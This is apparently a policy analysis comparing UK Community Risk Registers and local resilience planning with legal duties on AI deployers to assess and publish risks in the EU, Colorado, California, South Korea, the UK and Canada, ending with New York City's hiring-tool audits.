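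The assessment of local capabilities comes close to the evidence needed to judge whether local plans match the risks, but the Cabinet Office's progress report does not include results for particular areas or capabilities. Residents can therefore read about a flood risk in their Community Risk Register without learning how their forum did in the assessment of flood response. The assessment may also measure planning more than performance, since a government witness told a UK parliamentary committee that it looks at local capabilities "from a planning perspective".

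### What responders told the 2022 review

The government must review the 2005 Regulations every five years, and it has used these reviews to consider the whole Act. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022) drew on a public call for evidence held from July to September 2021. The call received 214 responses about the Act, including some from representatives of 33 of England's 38 forums. The review also drew on more than 50 hours of discussions with forums and local resilience staff, and on 11 detailed interviews with forum chairs.

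The call for evidence included some yes-or-no questions:

| Proposition | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| The Act's lists of responders have gaps | 69% |
| The Act should place specific duties on central government | 78% (93% of forums) |
| The conditions on using emergency powers should stay the same | 77% |
| The Act should no longer provide for regional emergency co-ordinators | 74% |

These percentages cover only the people who answered each question, and none measures whether plans matched the risks. The Cabinet Office described most of the information as qualitative and subjective, because consistency and co-operation are hard to measure. It also noted that its questions had steered people towards problems and possible improvements, so the responses may overstate the faults. But many responses came from the organisations whose work was under review, which could bias them the other way.

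The Cabinet Office concluded that the Act had "broadly served responders well" and needed only targeted changes. It judged the Act against objectives such as consistent activity, co-operation and freedom for local responders to make their own decisions. A forum could meet all of these and still have a poor plan for a flood.

It is also unclear how much responders would have done without the Act. The Cabinet Office stated in its review that collaboration would have been optional and "highly inconsistent", but argued in the annex on costs that responders would probably have spent the money on similar objectives anyway. Both could be true if the Act mainly changed how organisations work together and had little effect on how much they spend. The review cannot show how much difference the Act made, because it contains no comparison with places or periods that had no such duties.

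The most important weakness the 2022 review found was in assurance, meaning checks that the arrangements work. Inspectors examine some responders individually, but the Cabinet Office found no formal assurance of what forums do collectively. A fire service and the local hospital might both pass their inspections without anyone checking whether their plans fit together. Some forums also depended on the chair's "force of personality" or on the chair coming from the right organisation.

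The Cabinet Office recommended that responders report publicly on how they had met their duties, but admitted that this would not be enough to close the gap. An organisation can truthfully report that it assessed its risks, attended every meeting and published a register, even if it has never tested its plan. Requiring AI deployers to publish a register would have the same weakness unless somebody also checked their safeguards.

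The next review is due in March 2027. In its call for views, which closed on 4 October 2026, the Cabinet Office still describes the Act and its regulations as a "robust legislative framework", although it now says only that collaboration "may be" inconsistent without them. It will consider changes backed by clear reasoning, evidence and a cost-benefit analysis. That standard is reasonable, but the case for the existing law rests on mostly qualitative evidence and probably would not meet it.

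### The 2026 Lords report

On 16 November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee gave a much harsher verdict in *Are we ready?*, concluding that the government appeared complacent and the country was underprepared. It judged current plans largely out of date because each deals with a single emergency, such as a power cut or a cyber attack. Real crises can happen at the same time or set one another off.

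A different Lords committee had already made a similar criticism, calling the UK's risk management system "deficient and too inflexible", according to Research Professional News' *Lords committee says UK should become better at anticipating, preparing for*. The Covid-19 Inquiry also listed the neglect of interconnected risks among the flaws it found. The problem can persist even though official guidance favours general plans that work for emergencies with many different causes. A general evacuation plan can still fail if a flood and a power cut both require the same vehicles and staff on the same night.

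The committee recommended that the national assessment, the public National Risk Register, departments' plans and the national exercise programme should all cover scenarios in which several risks interact. It also wants the government to add emerging risks to these documents and adjust its capabilities as the threats develop. *Are we ready?* (Williams, 2026), a blog post named after the report, describes the proposal. Williams is a consultant whose firm has worked with the Cabinet Office on interconnected risks. The Cabinet Office has started on part of the proposal by building a digital version of the classified assessment, which should make it easier to see the effects of several risks at once. It planned to give the first departments access in July 2026.

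The committee also found dependencies that are easy to miss in a register with one entry for each type of emergency, because a dominant supplier doesn't cause an emergency until it fails. China supplies 80% of the active ingredient for the UK's penicillin antibiotics, and the last antibiotic factory in the UK closed in 2025. Nine retailers account for about 94.5% of the food sold through UK supermarkets.

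The Lords committee based its conclusions on evidence from witnesses, visits, a discussion with students and a simulated crisis. These are good ways to find weaknesses, but they do not show how many local plans have them. The committee and the Cabinet Office are also judging somewhat different things. The law can be robust while preparation is weak, especially if responders are required to have plans but nobody checks how good they are.

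### Money, authority and the new standards

The committee's main proposal for local planning is to give Local Resilience Forums statutory status and sustainable funding. In *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), its announcement of the report, the committee also called for regional centres to connect national decisions with local work, clear responsibilities for forums, and a national strategy with measurable objectives.

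Fairly consistent evidence points to a lack of funding, although much of it comes from people who want more funding. In 2022, responders told the Cabinet Office that limited resources and reliance on partners' budgets were damaging preparedness. In *Restoring resilience*, an opinion piece for a local government magazine, the MP Meg Hillier argued that cuts had left councils' ability to deal with crises at a critical point. Ford (2026) reported in *Lords inquiry finds councils left out of emergency planning* that the Lords committee had found a lack of funding and a lack of engagement between national and local government.

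Central government provided some core funding for English forums in a 2020/21 pilot and promised three more years from April 2022. It is now funding a trial of stronger leadership in five areas, including Northumbria, with a further £3.5 million for 2026/27, an average of about £700,000 per area. It is hard to know how much of the problem more funding would solve without a comparison of plans in well-funded and poorly funded areas.

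A separate remedy is to give forums statutory status. The Cabinet Office found in 2022 that nobody was clearly accountable for coordinating the work of a forum's members. Parliament could make a statutory forum accountable for this, particularly if it also gave the forum a budget and some power over its members. The main argument against statutory status is that local responders value their freedom to organise around local conditions, and the Cabinet Office warned in 2022 that sweeping changes could damage preparedness. Legal status alone would not improve a plan, and a forum with new duties but no new staff might spend more time on paperwork.

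On 26 November 2026, ten days after the Lords report, the government published a new edition of the Cabinet Office's *National Resilience Standards for Local Resilience Forums (LRFs)* (2020). It sets out minimum expectations, good practice and evidence that forums can use to show they are ready for emergencies. Forums use the standards to assess themselves. The new edition does not create statutory duties for responders or transfer their existing duties to the forum.

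The earlier edition of the standards gives some idea of what to expect. By 2022, most forums were using at least some of them, and the Cabinet Office thought they had made self-assessment more consistent and rigorous. But it also found that their voluntary status limited their effect, and recommended a legal duty on responders to have due regard to them. That duty would be modest, much like the existing one to have regard to official guidance.

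Reviews by other forums may add more. The government tested peer review in spring 2026 and intended to launch it fully by the autumn. Someone who runs emergency planning in another county is more likely to notice a weak plan than the people who wrote it. However, reviewers who expect a review in return may be reluctant to criticise harshly.

### Vulnerable people and data sharing

Plans that match the overall size of a risk can still fail the people it would hurt most. The Inquiry found that emergency planning had generally failed to account for how to look after vulnerable people. In 2022, the Cabinet Office recommended strengthening the law on Community Risk Registers to require responders to consider the make-up of the local population, particularly vulnerable groups, when they prepare and communicate the register. According to the UK government's progress report, the Grenfell Tower fire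 inquiry later asked for guidance that puts more emphasis on identifying vulnerable people.

In November 2025 the government gave departments new guidance on assessing how crises affect vulnerable people. It has also developed a tool that estimates how many people certain risks would affect disproportionately, and tried it out in the latest pandemic exercise. These estimates can help planners decide how many shelter places or home visits an area might need.

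During an emergency, though, responders need names and addresses. A council may know who receives care at home, while an electricity company knows who depends on powered medical equipment. In 2022, responders reported that local organisations interpreted information-sharing rules differently, which made it harder to work together. Some also felt that central government asked them for information without always sharing its own. In 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee was still asking for databases and data sharing that would ensure vulnerable people received information and support. A more accurate risk score would not fix these failures of planning and co-operation.

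### Do residents use the registers?

Publishing a register could help residents prepare, and might let them point out what responders had missed. There is very little evidence on whether either happens. The UK government published its first annual survey of public risk perception, resilience and preparedness in July 2025. Such a survey can track how well prepared people are, but researchers would need to compare people who had read their local register with similar people who had not to show whether the register made any difference.

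The indirect evidence is discouraging. The Lords committee found that the public expect more frequent emergencies and are ready to respond, but have "no clear, authoritative information" on how to prepare. Some registers, including Northumbria's, contain practical advice, so if the committee is right, many residents either never see it or do not regard it as authoritative.

A simple message may work better than a long document. The government's recent Be Ready campaign lists emergency supplies for households to buy, such as three days of provisions and three litres of drinking water per person per day. Williams reports that sales figures show a positive public response, but he does not give the figures. Households can follow the list without comparing risks, so the campaign's success would be weak evidence about whether people want to read a register.

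Clear cases of a register leading to a plan that worked are similarly hard to find. The Cabinet Office's list of recent emergencies includes the storms of January 2026, when it sent alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly, and an outbreak of meningitis B in Kent, where responders quickly organised vaccinations and antibiotics. Severe weather and human disease are standard entries in local registers, and earlier planning may well have helped in both cases. But the Cabinet Office does not trace either response back to a register. Doing so would require an entry that predated the emergency, a plan that followed from the entry, and some reason to think that responders would not have written the plan anyway. The last of these is the hardest to find, because a town that floods every few years would probably prepare for floods without a register.

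## What must organisations that deploy AI assess and publish by law?

Some laws require deployers to assess the harm their AI systems could do, but none described here requires them to publish a scored register of their AI risks. The European Union comes closest. It will require many public authorities to put a summary of their assessments in a public database when its rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. California requires businesses to send a summary of their assessments to a regulator. Colorado repealed its assessment duty before it took effect, and South Korea has postponed most enforcement of its new law.

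### How the EU classifies a system

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and an amendment called the Digital Omnibus changed it in July 2026. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the combined text. Most of the Act's duties fall on developers, which it calls "providers". Deployers have fewer duties, most of which apply only if the system counts as high-risk.

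Article 6 of the Act makes a system high-risk in two ways. The first applies if the system is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. Much medical software falls into this group. The second applies if the system has a use listed as high-risk in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, policing, migration, and the courts and elections.

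The tier therefore depends on what the system is for, and nobody has to score likelihood or impact. This avoids the ranking errors a risk matrix can produce, but it makes the tier very broad. A tool that screens job applicants for a ten-person firm is in the same tier as one that screens them for a national supermarket chain. The size and spread of the harm matter mainly when the European Commission adds a use to the list. Under Article 7, it must consider how widely organisations use such systems, whether people can opt out, whether the harm is reversible, and whether it would fall disproportionately on a particular group.

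### When a developer can classify its own system

Under Article 6(3), a system with a use on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The developer makes this judgement itself, and at least one of four conditions must apply:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
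- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as unusual grades from one teacher, and is not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so software that ranks job applicants by their predicted performance could not use the exemption.

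The developer must record its reasoning for the classification before it sells the system or puts it into service, register the system in an EU database, and show the reasoning to national authorities if they ask. Nobody has to approve the classification in advance. This is a practical arrangement, because regulators could not review every document-sorting tool and the developer usually knows best how its tool works. But the developer also has the most to gain from a low classification, which spares it a lot of testing and documentation. Its customers have little reason to object, because they escape the deployer duties for high-risk systems. Responders may also save themselves some planning by rating a flood too low, but they have no sales to gain from it.

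National authorities can re-examine a classification and fine a developer that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. How much this deters developers will depend on how many classifications the authorities check.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made it harder for the public to check a developer's claim that its system is not high-risk. The original Act required the database entry to include a short summary of the developer's reasons. The Omnibus deleted that summary, along with the list of countries where the system is available. The entry must still identify which of the four conditions the developer relied on, such as the developer's claim that a hiring tool does only preparatory work.

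The stated aim was to reduce costs and make registration more proportionate. The saving is probably small, because the developer must still write down its full reasoning for the authorities. The lawmakers did keep registration, which they called crucial for public accountability. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, the Commission proposed changing the registration rules in November 2025, and the provisional deal followed on 7 May 2026.

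Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. A company that used a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore face much heavier duties than one that bought a specialised hiring tool.

### What deployers must do with a high-risk system

Article 26 contains the main duties. A deployer of a high-risk system must:

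- use it according to the developer's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace, and tell people when a system on the Annex III list makes or helps to make decisions about them;
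- suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities if there is reason to think the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately.

Most of these are safeguards, so the Act goes further than the rules on Community Risk Registers, which do not require responders to make any hazard less likely. The duty to suspend a dangerous system is especially strong. However, the list is much the same for every high-risk system, and a deployer monitors its system using the developer's instructions. If those instructions leave out a way the system can fail, all of the developer's customers might miss it.

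### Who must assess the effect on people's rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure.

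The assessment must describe how, when and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if those risks materialise, including how people can complain. Because the deployer has to name the affected groups, the assessment is better suited to finding concentrated risks than a single impact score.

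Article 27 does not require the deployer to rate the risks or set a level of risk at which it must not use the system. Under Article 27 alone, a council could report a serious risk that its system will wrongly refuse people housing support, describe its complaints procedure and start using the system. Article 9 is stricter for developers, who must adopt measures that reduce the remaining risk to a level they judge acceptable.

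In similar cases, deployers can rely on an earlier assessment or one from the developer. This saves effort, but a reused assessment may leave out people who depend on the service in a particular area. The Omnibus also lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must produce a questionnaire for the whole exercise, including an automated tool. The deployer sends the completed questionnaire to its national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

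These rules produce some odd differences between deployers:

| Deployer and use | Must it assess the effect on rights? | Must it publish a summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Council deciding who gets housing benefits | Yes | Yes |
| Police force using face recognition | Yes | No |
| Bank scoring loan applicants | Yes | No |
| Supermarket chain screening job applicants | No | No |
| Public hospital using software to decide which scans a doctor reads first | Probably not | Probably not |

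The hospital's software would probably be high-risk as a medical device, and Article 27 does not apply to that group. Article 27 would apply if the software also counted as emergency patient triage, which is on the Annex III list.

### What goes in the public database

Article 49 requires developers to register the systems listed in Annex III, and public authorities to register their use of them. Under Article 26, a public authority may not use a high-risk system if it finds that the developer has not registered it. Private deployers do not have to register unless they act on a public authority's behalf.

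A public authority's entry in the EU AI Act's database must include the authority's name, a link to the developer's entry, and summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments. It does not have to include a risk rating, test results or the full assessments. Article 71 requires the database to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a researcher could compare the risks that several councils identified for the same benefits system. This is hard to do with UK Community Risk Registers because each local resilience forum chooses its own format.

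Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Deployers do not have to enter their assessment summaries there, but the market surveillance authority receives the results separately. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead.

Some secrecy may be justified, since details of a border system might help people evade it. But the Act keeps whole fields of use out of public view, including fields where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. UK responders instead decide which pieces of information are too sensitive to publish. A similar approach could let a police force publish the groups at risk from face recognition without revealing where it puts the cameras.

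### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July and came into force three days later. It moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

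The postponement covers Articles 6, 26 and 27 but not Article 49, which is in a later part of the same chapter. The registration duty has therefore applied since August 2026, but it probably has little effect because the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet.

Older systems get a more generous exemption. If a developer puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model, so a company could buy an unchanged hiring tool in 2029 and still have no Article 26 duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Developers update software often, so many products may soon lose the exemption, but it gives developers a reason to describe their updates as minor.

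For now, deployers in the EU mainly have to avoid the uses that Article 5 bans, support their staff's understanding of AI, and meet some disclosure rules, such as labelling deepfakes. None of these duties requires a general risk assessment.

### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments and use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Many would also have had to publish a statement on their websites about the high-risk systems they used and how they managed the risk of discrimination. These statements would have been close to a public risk register for private companies, but no deployer was ever required to publish one.

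Colorado lawmakers first moved the start date of the state's AI Act from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the required impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes this change to concern about overregulation. The new law also removes the specific duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, though other laws still prohibit discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

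As of early December 2026, deployers in Colorado have no duties under either Act. The new Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules by then, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. The rules were still in draft at the attorney general's hearing on 26 October. The attorney general's department has promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that such a promise does not bind future decisions.

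A lawsuit by the AI company xAI adds some doubt about the 1 January deadline. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement of the earlier Act was suspended after xAI challenged it in April. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that the case could delay the new Act as well. But on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, an article for an association of privacy professionals, still gave 1 January as the deadline.

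Colorado's new Act covers decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education, healthcare, insurance and essential public services. The deployer must judge whether its tool "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. If it does, the deployer must give notice that it uses the tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must then explain the tool's role and the person's rights, including the right to correct wrong data. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* also lists record-keeping and human review among the requirements. The Act does not exempt small organisations.

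A rejected tenant may find these rights more useful than an entry in a register. But each person learns only about their own case, so a hundred rejected tenants could all receive explanations without any of them discovering that the tool rejects one group far more often than others.

### California

California's rules come from its privacy regulator and apply to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half of their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Mondaq's *CPPA Adopts ADMT, Cybersecurity and Risk Assessment Regulations* lists selling personal data and using automated technology for major decisions among the activities that require a risk assessment.

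A business must assess a new activity before starting it. It must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, according to *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that began before 2026 and are still going. The 45-day rule suits AI because a new version of a model can suddenly change the risk.

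According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses must submit only a summary of their assessments and an attestation that they completed them, although Mondaq's summary describes businesses submitting the full assessments. The first filings are due by 1 April 2028, more than seven years after the November 2020 ballot measure (Future of Privacy Forum, *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief*, 2025). The rules do not require businesses to publish any of these documents.

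The safeguards for automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains that businesses must give notice before they use the technology, tell people on request how it reached a decision about them, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human reviewer, with some exceptions. Using the technology triggers these safeguards, and an assessment that finds higher risk does not add to them. Under the underlying statute, the aim of assessment is to restrict or prohibit activities whose privacy risks outweigh their benefits, but the business itself judges whether they do.

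The business also decides whether it is covered. The rules on automated decisions apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making, so a lender can avoid them by having an employee make the final decision. The employee must understand the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. A genuine review is a valuable safeguard, but if the employee approves nearly everything after a few seconds, the lender appears exempt while the risk stays the same, and the regulator would have to look at how the employee works to notice.

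Campaigners and industry both disliked the final version. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, thought earlier drafts were stronger and called the risk assessment rules "hollowed out in troubling ways". TechNet, an industry group, still considered them too broad.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). It covers businesses that develop AI or offer products or services using it. A company that only uses someone else's tool for its own internal work may fall outside the Act, so it covers fewer deployers than the EU's AI Act.

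The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes two tiers of systems under the Act, and a system can be in both. Article 32 requires safety measures for high-performance systems, while Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact systems, such as those used in healthcare, hiring and lending.

In South Korea, a business must review whether its AI system is high-impact, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm its conclusion. Developers in the EU have no equivalent way to get an official answer in advance under Article 6(3). The Korean approach could prevent some honest mistakes, but asking is optional, so a business that suspects the ministry would call its system high-impact can choose not to ask.

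If an AI system is high-impact, businesses must manage its risks, explain its results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. They must also tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact AI, but they need only make an effort to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. Much of the detail is in the ministry's guidelines, which IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes as interpretive and not legally binding.

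Enforcement has hardly begun. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. There is therefore little evidence yet on whether businesses classify their systems honestly.

### Laws on developers

Some other laws require more publication, but they apply to the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, along with a summary of their assessments when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.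 A system that wrongly refused housing support to a few hundred people would not meet this definition, and the developer might not know that a council was using its model this way.

### What UK law asks of private deployers

The UK has no general AI law in force, and private deployers have no general duty to publish their AI risks. Older laws still apply. Employers must assess risks to health and safety, and equality law prohibits discrimination whether a person or a program makes the decision. The EU's AI Act also applies to UK companies if people in the EU use their systems' output.

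Data protection law comes closest to requiring a register. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for individuals, which includes many uses of AI. In the regulator's sample template, organisations record the likelihood and severity of each harm and give an overall rating of low, medium or high, so many private deployers already use a small risk matrix. If a high risk remains after the planned safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator before it goes ahead. Responders have no such duty when they give a risk the top rating in a Community Risk Register.

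The organisation rates the remaining risk itself, though, and avoids the consultation if it chooses medium. It does not have to publish the assessment, so outsiders can rarely question the rating. If it makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement, it must also tell them about the decision and let them challenge it and obtain human intervention.

The table compares these laws with the Community Risk Register. Most of the laws do not use numbers, so for those "score" means a classification or a written assessment.

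| System | Who scores | Who checks | What is published | What the score obliges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk rules from December 2027) | Lawmakers list the high-risk uses; developers can exempt their own systems | National authorities | Public authorities' assessment summaries, except in policing, migration and critical infrastructure | Oversight, monitoring and logs; an impact assessment for some deployers |
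| Colorado (from January 2027) | The deployer judges whether its tool materially influences a listed decision | Attorney general | Notice that the deployer uses the tool | Notice, explanation, correction of data and human review |
| California | The business decides whether it is covered and assesses itself | Privacy regulator, which receives a summary | Nothing from the assessment | No fixed safeguard; automated decisions separately require notice, access, and an opt-out or appeal |
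| South Korea | The business, which can ask the ministry to confirm | Science ministry, with most fines deferred | Notice to users | Risk management, explanation, user protection and human oversight |
| UK data protection law | The organisation | Data protection regulator, mainly when a high risk remains | Nothing from the assessment | Consultation with the regulator if a high risk remains |
| Community Risk Register | Responders, using likelihoods from central government | Mostly other responders; no inspectorate | In practice a register, often without scores | A level of planning that guidance recommends |

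## Have existing AI registers changed what deployers do?

Existing AI registers have led governments and employers to publish more about the systems they use, but there is little evidence that this has made the systems safer. The clearest change in behaviour was in New York City, where some employers stopped or reduced their use of AI hiring tools after the city began to require published audits. Canada's scheme is the closest match to a tiered risk register, because a department's score determines which safeguards it must adopt. The UK, the Netherlands and the US also publish registers, but these have large gaps.

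### How Canada turns points into safeguards

Canadian federal departments must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated system to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This would include software that helps decide who gets a visa, but not a tool that summarises internal meetings.

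The assessment is a questionnaire that awards points. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four impact levels. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches requirements to each level:

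| Level | Share of maximum score | Expert review | Who makes the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0% to 25% | None | The system can | None |
| II | 26% to 50% | At least one expert | The system can | None |
| III | 51% to 75% | At least one expert | A human must | Head of the department |
| IV | 76% to 100% | At least two experts | A human must | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

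From Level II upwards, the department must also publish the expert review or a summary of it, tell the public that it uses the system, and tell anyone refused a benefit or service why. At Levels III and IV, it needs a plan for what to do if the system is unavailable. Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias and monitoring results.

Canada links scores to action much more firmly than the UK does for its responders. A Canadian department must not let a system that scores Level III make the final decision, whereas UK guidance only recommends the planning that follows a very high rating in a Community Risk Register.

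If a department does not know the answer to a question, though, the scoring instructions are to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that bought a system and knows little about how it works could therefore get a lower level than one that investigated the same system thoroughly. A more cautious scheme would give unknown answers the highest score.

The score also adds together points for very different subjects. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for the system's impact on people. A system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision, and no other points, would get 60. That is 36% of the available points, which would put it at Level II and allow it to make decisions without a human. Few real systems would score this way, since most that seriously affect people also use personal data, but the example shows that a system that could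 do severe harm can still get a fairly low total.

A department can also lower its score by reporting safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of the safeguard points (currently 62 of 77), the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with 99 risk points, or 59% of the maximum, would be at Level III. The deduction would lower it to 84 points and Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but most of these points come from the department's own answers about its procedures. A documented process for testing data might earn points even if the tests were poor.

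### One model, two levels

One example of the scoring in practice comes from employment insurance in Canada. When officials receive new information about a claim, they may have to recalculate the benefit, and a large backlog of old recalculations had built up. The employment department trained a model to predict whether each one would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department could then close the files marked "no change" and send the others to its officers.

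The model scored 27 points in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. Of these, 14 were for data, including 4 for using personal information and 4 for combining several sources. Another 3 were for working in an area of intense public scrutiny, and 3 were for replacing a human decision. The other 7 were for the type of benefit and for effects that the department described as minor, brief and reversible.

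The result was Level II, so the department had to consult at least one expert, post a plain-language notice, explain any refusal of a benefit, and document how the system worked. It did not have to involve a human in each decision or get special approval.

Employment and Social Development Canada later published an assessment of what appears to be almost the same model. The score rose from 27 points to 30, but the result dropped from Level II to Level I. The department no longer had to consult an expert, post a notice or document how the system worked, and it could publish a general explanation of common results instead of explaining each refusal. The level probably fell because the questionnaire had grown. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool had a maximum of 126 points, and 30 points is 24% of that. The maximum must have been below 108 when 27 points reached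 Level II. The model apparently gained few points from the added questions, so its percentage fell even though its score rose.

The department had also changed some answers. It no longer thought the project was under intense public scrutiny, and it described the model as supporting officers instead of replacing a human decision. The department may have had good reasons for both changes, but it did not explain them in the published form.

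The answers also raise doubts about how well the score reflects the risk. In the first assessment, the department estimated that about 10% of recalculations would change a benefit, and that the model identified unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. The department did not define accuracy, but if it meant that 90% of the files marked "no change" were unchanged, the model was no better than marking every file that way.

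A claimant whose file the model wrongly closed would lose about $300 in the median case and $900 on average. An average so far above the median means that some people would lose much more than $900, which is a small example of a concentrated risk. The department still chose "little to no impact" for people's economic interests, which added a single point. The later assessment omits both dollar amounts. It mentions that the department does roughly 300,000 recalculations a year, but no question in it awarded points for the number of people affected.

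The later assessment also describes two sensible safeguards: staff would check a random sample of the files marked "no change", and an officer would recalculate the benefit if the claimant asked about it. These safeguards probably matter more to claimants than the difference between Level I and Level II, and neither depended on the level.

### How many Canadian systems have an assessment?

Departments were slow to publish assessments. Early in the scheme, only one had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself, according to a newspaper report cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, reported 22 by August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect. Its *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that nearly half came from the immigration department. The Government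 of Canada's *Open Government Portal* has more from 2025, including one on help with student loan repayments.

In *CIMM* (2023), a briefing for members of parliament, the immigration department (IRCC) reported that it had published more assessments than any other department and had received a perfect score for compliance in a government management review. This is good evidence that it completed the process, but it does not show whether applicants got fairer decisions.

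In November 2025 the Canadian government also published a register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 federal institutions. The share of systems that lack a required assessment depends on how many of the 409 need one, so it can't be calculated from this total and the 22 assessments alone. The assessment is only for systems involved in administrative decisions, 86% of the systems in the register are for internal use, and some are still in development. The two counts are also more than a year apart.

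Das and colleagues found that the entries describe what a system can do, who developed it and which data it uses, but usually leave out how staff exercise discretion, what training they get and how they handle uncertainty. They warn that registers could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". They examined only departments' descriptions of their systems, so staff training may be excellent even where an entry omits it. Still, a resident often could not find out from the register whether a caseworker can overrule the software.

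The Canadian government knows about some of the problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation draft, listed scope, expert reviews and the timing of publication among the scheme's challenges. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) added an explicit duty to approve each assessment before publishing it. Approval might catch careless answers, but the official responsible for the assessment works for the department that wants to use the system.

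### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to private employers, so it is a better guide than the Canadian scheme to how companies would respond to a publication duty. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion have had to get an independent audit of each tool for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the audit on their websites, and tell candidates for each vacancy that they use the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

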